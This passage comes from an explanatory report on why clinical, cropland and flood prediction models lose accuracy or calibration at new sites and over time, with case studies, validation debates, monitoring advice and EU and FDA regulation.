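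Other hospitals got such different results that no single figure from Epic could have been right for all of them. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83. The model did worse at hospitals where sepsis and cancer were more common, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*.

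Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* explains that this version is trained on each hospital's own records and uses a clinical definition of sepsis. Epic reported an AUC of 0.83 to 0.86 at three sites. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) then tested the new version on 227,091 patient visits at four US health systems, just after each began using it.

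| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Patients with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Alert threshold that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged patients who had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

This time the predicted AUC was about right or too low. The older version, running silently on the same patients, had AUCs between 0.65 and 0.84. But the new version's results don't show that a score from one hospital would hold at another, because all four health systems had tuned the model on their own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues could not say how it would have performed without that tuning.

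The alert threshold did not transfer between sites. Michigan catches 60% of sepsis cases with a threshold of 14 and would have caught fewer with Emory's threshold of 37. A high AUC did not guarantee useful alerts either. MetroHealth had the best AUC, but a smaller share of its alerts were correct than in Oregon, mainly because sepsis was rarer at MetroHealth.

The measured figures may also be somewhat too high. On Epic's advice, the team left out patients who developed sepsis in their first hour before a blood count was available. These patients made up 10% to 30% of sepsis cases, depending on the site. Staff could also see the alerts, which can prompt a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, and a patient counted as a sepsis case only if someone ordered both. The recorded sepsis rate did not change when the new version arrived, so this effect was probably small.

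### How often scores fall elsewhere

It is hard to judge from one vendor's model how often this happens. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* cites a review of deep-learning studies that tested models on outside data. Most models did worse on that data, and in almost a quarter of the studies the score fell by more than 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1.

*There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) describes a test of 104 models for heart disease. The median AUC was 0.76 on the developers' data and 0.64 on new data from clinical trials. Patients in a trial tend to resemble each other, which makes them harder to rank by risk. After the researchers adjusted for this, the median was 0.68, so about a third of the drop came from the similarity of the patients rather than faults in the models.

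The most discouraging result comes from psychiatry. *Illusory generalizability of clinical prediction models* (Chekroud, Hawrilenko and colleagues, 2024) used data from five trials of antipsychotic drugs to predict which patients with schizophrenia would be in remission after four weeks. The data covered 1,513 patients and 217 inputs, including symptoms, psychiatric history and blood tests. Scores are in balanced accuracy, where 0.50 is chance level.

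| Test | Average | Results above chance |
|---|---|---|
| Same patients the model trained on | 0.72 | 5 of 5 |
| Cross-validation within a trial | 0.60 | 3 of 5 |
| Model from one trial, tested on another | 0.54 | 3 of 20 |
| Model from four trials, tested on the fifth | 0.54 | 2 of 5 |

Two-thirds of the fall from 0.72 to 0.54 had happened by the second row. That part came from overfitting, which any test on unseen patients would reveal. Only the last 0.06 came from moving to another trial, and a score of 0.60 had little room to fall further. Still, someone who trusted cross-validation would have believed that these models had modest skill, and holding out a whole trial would have corrected that belief.

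Chekroud and colleagues suggest three explanations: the patients differed too much, the trials did not collect the right information, or outcomes depend on details of each trial. The trials did cover very different people, from teenagers to older adults, but predictions showed little sign of carrying over even between the most similar trials. All five were carefully run drug trials, and the team expects ordinary clinics to vary more.

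Newer hospital studies report smaller drops in performance when a model is used in the hospital where it was developed. In *From prediction to practice*, a hospital's model for predicting missed MRI appointments had an AUC of 0.65 in validation and 0.61 over 13 months of live data, during which nobody acted on its predictions. The model's most important input was the reason for the appointment. Staff had left this as "None Given" for 13% to 15% of appointments in the early training years, but the share fell to 5% or 6% as the project went on. This change in how staff recorded the reason may have made the model somewhat less accurate.

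*Prospective validation and real-time implementation* reports a modest but statistically significant fall in AUC for a model that predicts death after surgery. Its developers trained it on both inpatients and outpatients but used it only for inpatients. Outpatients rarely die after surgery, so leaving them out probably made it harder to rank patients by risk. A system that searches clinical notes for side effects of cancer immunotherapy also did worse on new notes than on old ones, though it had an F1 of 0.76 over three months, according to *An agentic AI system enhances clinical detection of immune-related adverse events*.

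### When the ranking holds but the risks are wrong

A model can keep its AUC for years while its predictions become badly wrong. EuroSCORE predicts the risk of dying in hospital after heart surgery. Van Calster and colleagues describe how it did on 317,292 operations in Britain and Ireland:

| | Start of period (2001) | End of period (2011) |
|---|---|---|
| Average predicted risk | 5.6% | 7.6% |
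| Patients who died | 4.1% | 2.8% |
| Deaths / predicted deaths | 0.73 | 0.37 |

The model's AUC moved between 0.79 and 0.85 with no clear decline, although by the end the model predicted nearly three times as many deaths as occurred. AUC depends only on how the model ranks patients by risk, so it would stay the same even if every predicted risk doubled. Surgery had become safer, and surgeons may have become more willing to operate on frail patients. A team that held out the latest year and reported only AUC would have passed the model every time.

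Calibration is the match between predicted risks and actual frequencies. Van Calster and colleagues say that a change of place or time usually reduces calibration more than it reduces AUC. Calibration matters whenever someone acts above a fixed level of risk. For example, a doctor who orders a biopsy when the predicted risk of cancer is at least 10% will order too many if the model overstates the risk.

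### Cropland maps in eight African countries

Researchers can also check a map after its release. In *How accurate are existing land cover maps for agriculture in Sub-Saharan Africa?*, Kerner, Nakalembe and colleagues (2023) checked 11 public maps against probability samples from eight countries, with 3,386 points in all. At least two people labelled each point without knowing what the maps showed. The figures are F1 scores for cropland.

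| Country | WorldCover | GLAD | Esri | Average of 11 maps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rwanda | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Tanzania | 0.73 | 0.69 | 0.29 | 0.62 |
| Malawi | 0.76 | 0.66 | 0.42 | 0.60 |
| Togo | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.20 | 0.58 |
| Zambia | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.58 |
| Kenya | 0.43 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.56 |
| Uganda | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.41 | 0.44 |
| Mali | 0.43 | 0.33 | 0.00 | 0.21 |

All of these maps cover at least a continent, and a single accuracy figure for an area that large doesn't show how well a map works in Mali. Esri's map missed all the cropland in the Mali sample but was still 97% accurate there, because only about 2% of the points were cropland. The standard errors are around 0.2 in most countries, so many of the differences between maps within a country could be noise.

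As in the WorldCereal test in Tanzania, the rarity of cropland explains much of Mali's low F1. WorldCover found 81% of the cropland there, but only 30% of the land it marked as cropland was correct. With cropland at 2% of the land, those figures mean that it wrongly marked about 4% of the rest. The same error rates in a country that is 40% cropland would give an F1 of about 0.87. A ministry in Mali would still have a map where most of the land marked as cropland is something else.

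The maps disagree partly because they define cropland differently. One includes orchards, coffee and fallow land, while WorldCover includes only annual crops. In every country, all 11 maps agreed that a pixel was cropland in less than 0.5% of cases. However, Kerner and colleagues kept only points on which all labellers agreed, which probably removed some of the hardest places and raised the scores.

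The age of a map mattered less than its location. Excluding one map from 2009, the correlation between F1 and the number of years between a map and the test labels was close to zero. This is weak evidence because the maps also differ in method and resolution. But it fits the WorldCereal tests, where cropland scores held up better in a new year than in new countries.

WorldCereal's older cropland system comes closest to having all three scores. Its F1 was 0.856 on a random split, 0.810 in held-out countries, and 0.90 and 0.81 in two independent checks of the published map. The gap between the two checks (0.09) is about twice the gap between the two development tests (0.046), so the choice of check sites can affect the score more than the way the labels are split.

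### Flood forecasts for rivers without gauges

Google's flood model had to pass a held-out test because its most important use is on rivers without gauges. *AI Increases Global Access to Reliable Flood Forecasts* (Nearing, Cohen and colleagues, 2023) reports that the model's forecasts of extreme floods on such rivers, up to five days ahead, were about as reliable as, or more reliable than, same-day estimates from the Global Flood Awareness System, a leading global model. The extra warning would be valuable in poorer countries, which often have few gauges.

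Nobody can directly score a forecast for a river without a gauge, before or after deployment. Tests have to use rivers with gauges and withhold their measurements from the model, which works well only if gauged and ungauged rivers behave alike. After deployment, satellite flood maps could check some of the forecasts, but the maps have their own errors and can disagree widely, as they did about the Nigerian flood. The published result also compares two systems, while a village that receives the warnings needs to know how many are false alarms. That number depends on the river and on the threshold for a warning.

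Flood forecasts have one advantage over medical ones when they are tested in use. Evacuating a village after a warning doesn't change whether the river rises, so the forecast can still be checked against what happens.

### Testing again at every site

Youssef, Pencina and colleagues (2023) argue in *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced* that tests at other hospitals are the wrong goal. They say developers choose outside datasets because they are available rather than because they resemble the hospitals that will buy the model. Many models also use inputs that reflect how a hospital works, such as when staff order tests. The researchers write that if such a model worked equally well in Palo Alto, Durham and Mumbai, that result would need explaining. They want each hospital to test a model on its own patients before using it, and to repeat the test regularly.

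Van Calster and colleagues give an example of how such inputs can mislead. A model for spotting hip fractures in X-rays had an AUC of 0.78 on a random split. The AUC fell to 0.67 when researchers compared patients of similar age, sex and weight, with similar pain and falls, and to 0.52 when they also matched details such as the scanner model and how urgent the X-ray was. The model had apparently learned which scanners and orders go with fractures, and those patterns would differ at another hospital.

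A hospital can test a model on past records first, then run it in silent mode, where it makes predictions on live data but nobody sees them. A silent trial of a lung cancer model used slides that did not yet exist when the developers finished the model, according to *Real-world deployment of a fine-tuned pathology foundation model*. This rules out leakage from the test slides, but a silent trial can't show what doctors will do with the predictions.

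The main difficulty is the time a test takes. Van Calster and colleagues cite a rule of thumb that a test needs at least 100 to 200 cases of the rarer outcome. At MetroHealth's sepsis rate of 1.8%, that takes about 5,600 to 11,100 visits. MetroHealth has that many visits in three to six weeks, but a small hospital with 5,000 visits a year would need one to two years, and by then its patients or procedures may have changed. It would also need staff who can run the test.

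Supporters of outside tests reply that a hospital has to choose a model before it can test one. *From bedside to bench* calls external validation essential for any tool used outside the place where it was developed, and notes that testing after deployment has its own problems. Results from many hospitals also show buyers how much a model's score varies. Van Calster and colleagues cite a model for predicting death from COVID-19 that researchers tested on 24 groups of patients. Its average AUC was 0.77, but the 95% range for a new group was 0.63 to 0.87. The ratio of actual to predicted deaths could be anywhere from 0.23 to 1.89. From those ranges, a buyer would know that the model might rank patients reasonably well but that its risk figures would need local correction.

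These positions are closer than the papers' titles suggest. Van Calster and colleagues want both kinds of test, and *Bridging the Artificial Intelligence Translation Gap in Perioperative Pulmonary and Respiratory Complications* proposes matching the test to the planned use. A hospital that builds a model for itself can focus on testing it with later local data and in a silent trial, while a company that sells to many hospitals also needs results from many of them. Small hospitals benefit most from tests run by others because they are the least able to run their own.

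### Monitoring before the answers arrive

After deployment, the true answers often come late. A crop map's errors become clear only after someone surveys the fields, and a model that predicts death within 30 days can't have a final score for at least 30 days. If the model predicts 20 deaths among 100 patients and eight have died after ten days, it may seem to overstate the risk, but the other 12 deaths may still come. A team should score only patients whose full 30 days have passed, so the score will reflect predictions made at least 30 days earlier.

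Meanwhile it can track measures that need no labels: how many inputs are missing, how late they arrive, how their values are distributed and how often the model raises an alert. The hospital with the MRI model could have seen the "None Given" category shrinking long before it had enough missed appointments to measure a drop in accuracy.

In *Validation is not enough*, Kopanitsa (2026) followed four AI systems in use at one large healthcare organisation. Calibration drifted in all four, often before any change in how well they ranked patients. The decline was more closely linked to missing and late data than to changes in the patients, and these data problems gave an early warning. Four anonymous systems are a small sample, and the study excluded retrained systems, so it shows what happens to models that nobody updates.

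Label-free checks can miss concept shift because the inputs may still look normal. The team therefore still needs some fresh labels. A small random sample labelled quickly each month is more useful for detecting concept shift than a large batch of whichever labels arrive first.

Even with complete labels, measured accuracy can be misleading once people act on the predictions. Suppose a model flags 100 patients, 30 of whom would get worse without treatment, and treatment prevents this in 15 of the 30. The share of correct alerts then appears to fall from 30% to 15% because the alerts helped patients. In the sepsis study, alerts could instead make the model look more accurate, by leading doctors to order the tests that made a patient count as a case. Running a model silently before launch, with its alerts hidden from staff, gives a baseline free of both effects. Wong, Currey and colleagues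 could not do this for both versions because the hospitals relied on the alerts for patient care.

### What regulators ask for

Article 10 of the European Union's AI Act requires the training, validation and test data for a high-risk system to take into account the geographical setting where people are meant to use it, as far as the system's purpose requires. The article doesn't prescribe a held-out region or a minimum score. A developer could meet the requirement with local labels in a random split, or with a separate test in each country.

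An amending law has postponed these rules. It came into force on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. The rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems and from 2 August 2028 to those built into products. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* explains that the delay is partly meant to give companies time to get the technical standards, which should turn the legal requirements into working procedures.

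The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published draft guidance for medical devices with AI in January 2025. *FDA issues draft guidance on developing and managing AI-enabled devices* (Al-Faruque, 2025) reports that the draft covers a product's whole life. The law firm Hogan Lovells says in *AI as health care* that the draft encourages developers to test on representative populations and to monitor for drift after sale. In early 2026, the FDA still listed the final version as planned for publication.

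In August 2025, the FDA finished guidance on plans for changing a device after approval. A developer that sets out future changes in such a plan can make them without a new application each time, provided the device stays safe and effective. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* describes the guidance as non-binding. Such plans could make it easier to retrain a device when monitoring shows that it has drifted.
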